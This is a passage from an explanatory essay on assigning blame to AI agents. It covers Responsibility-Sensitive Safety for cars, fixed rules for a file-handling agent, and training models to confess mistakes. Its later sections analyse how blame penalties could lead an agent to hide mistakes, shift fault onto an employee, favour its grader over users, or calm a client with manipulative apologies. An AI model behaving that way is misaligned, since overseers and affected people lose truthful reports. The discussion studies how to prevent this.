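A developer can also avoid relying on a model's judgement by setting rules in advance for who is at fault. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because another car can always run into it. They argued that it can still guarantee never to cause one, if it follows a few rules and its assumptions about other drivers hold. It must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, not insist on its right of way, take care where it can't see well, and avoid any crash it can without causing another.

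For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a before it responds, and must then brake at b or harder. B is the hardest that the front car might brake. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops.

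Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. Let ρ be 1 second, a be 2 m/s², b be 4 m/s² and B be 8 m/s². Then d is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres. If the front car brakes and the rear car hits it after following more closely than this, the rear car is to blame, unless the front car had just cut in.

RSS handles the case of the uncle who braked at a yellow light better than Jiang and Naumov's definition, which made him solely responsible when the lorry hit him. If the lorry can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and the other numbers stay the same, RSS requires it to stay 92.8 metres back. Its driver therefore has to leave more room because of the lorry's weight, and can't use that weight as an excuse.

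The RSS formula captures the ordinary human norm that drivers should leave enough room to stop. But it leaves out much of what people consider when they blame a driver. It ignores whether he was hurrying to hide cocaine or a present for his parents, and whether the crash killed anyone. Leaving out so much removes several known biases, but it also removes some excuses that people would accept, such as a sudden illness.

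The judgement also depends on the numbers chosen for the model. If the developer assumes that its car will always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls from 56.5 metres to 36.3, and a car following at 50 metres is no longer at fault. Very cautious numbers cause problems too, because other drivers will pull into the gap. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a voluntary standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that safety models of this kind should make about other road users. It doesn't require RSS or fix the values. Mobileye has built RSS into its driving systems, but courts use traffic and negligence law to decide who is at fault.

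A similar rule for the file agent might forbid it to delete anything permanently unless a second copy exists. Askell and colleagues think fixed rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Permanent deletion often meets all three conditions. But the rule would not stop the agent from emailing the scans to the wrong client. RSS suits road traffic because cars can affect each other in only a few ways, whereas an agent with access to a company's systems can take thousands of different actions.

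### Penalising blame and rewarding admissions

Penalising an agent whenever it is to blame, and letting it work out how to behave, could give it a reason to conceal evidence. Beckers suggests that an AI system could use his definition to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. Mu and Najib let their cars trade responsibility against reward. In both proposals, a formula determines responsibility from a complete model of what happened, so an agent can't escape blame by concealing anything. In practice, a human reviewer or another model would usually assign the blame, and could judge only from the evidence provided.

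Suppose an agent loses 10 points whenever a reviewer blames it for a mistake, and reviewers find 20% of the mistakes it doesn't report. It loses 10 points if it reports a mistake, but only 2 on average if it keeps quiet. The developer could add a penalty for concealed mistakes that reviewers find, but the penalty would have to exceed 40 points to make reporting the better choice for the agent, or 190 if reviewers found only 5% of unreported mistakes. Even then, the agent could report the mistake but describe it so that an employee seemed to be at fault.

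Training can make even a well-meaning model respond to these incentives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more. The study wasn't about blame, and a released model would also have had safety training. But it suggests that if a grader assigns blame, a model may learn to satisfy the grader even when the client would rather know the truth.

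The alternative is to stop penalising the model for admitting a mistake. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer. In the example above, this would cut the penalty for reporting from 10 points to zero, so the agent would gain nothing by keeping quiet. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

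This works only for mistakes that the model can recognise. The file agent couldn't have confessed to destroying a client's only records if it still thought they were old scans, but it could have confessed to deleting a folder without opening it. This is one reason to ask a model what it did and didn't do, as well as whether it did anything wrong. The reports also went to the developer, and a model that confesses in a separate report may still mislead the client. The developer therefore has to train and test what the model tells the people it has harmed.

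People have arrangements like this too. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential programme, because it would rather learn about dangerous mistakes than punish a few of them. Such programmes differ from ordinary blame, in which a confession reduces the penalty but seldom removes it. Pilots are still answerable, since they have to explain what happened. These programmes seem a better model for an agent than a disciplinary hearing, especially if punishing the agent would only change what it reports.

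### Predicting blame without obeying it

A developer who wants an agent to understand human blame without copying its faults could separate predicting blame from deciding what to do. One part of the system would predict how a particular group of people would judge an act, and the developer would score it only on accuracy, using surveys the model had not seen. Another part would choose actions using norms set by the developer, such as ignoring luck or keeping a second copy of everything. This part could use the prediction, but rewarding it for lowering the predicted blame would again give the agent a reason to hide its mistakes.

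Whether a model understands people's judgements and whether it agrees with them need separate tests. When a model in the kidney study chose a lottery, it may have misunderstood people or merely disagreed with them. To find out which, researchers would have had to ask it what most people would choose and compare its answer with the survey.

A system like this could easily mislead its users, as Hosseini and colleagues feared would happen to doctors. When it advises a doctor, it should therefore state whose judgements it predicted, what norm it used instead, and who chose that norm. Its recommendation might read, "Most people in a survey would favour Patient A because of Patient B's drinking. I recommend drawing lots, because this hospital doesn't count past habits when two patients would benefit equally." The doctor could then reject the recommendation for the right reason. The system should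 also name the survey, because a prediction based on American students could be wrong about the patient's own family.

The agent should also be open about using predictions to choose its words. Suppose it predicts that the accounting firm's client will stop asking about backups if it apologises warmly enough. It could use that prediction to calm him down without saying anything false. Askell and colleagues propose asking whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them, and whether the person would be upset to find out. The client would have good reason to be upset. If the agent predicted instead that he would blame the employee for permissions she never set, it could use that prediction to correct him, and could tell him it was doing so.

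People will ignore a statement of norms attached to every reply, so the agent should include one only when a difference between its norms and the user's could change what someone does. If the client and the agent agree that the firm should have kept backups, the agent has nothing to disclose. But if the agent judges the firm just as it would have if the paper originals had been found, it should tell the client that its judgement of the firm's carelessness leaves out his loss, because he may be about to decide whether to sue.
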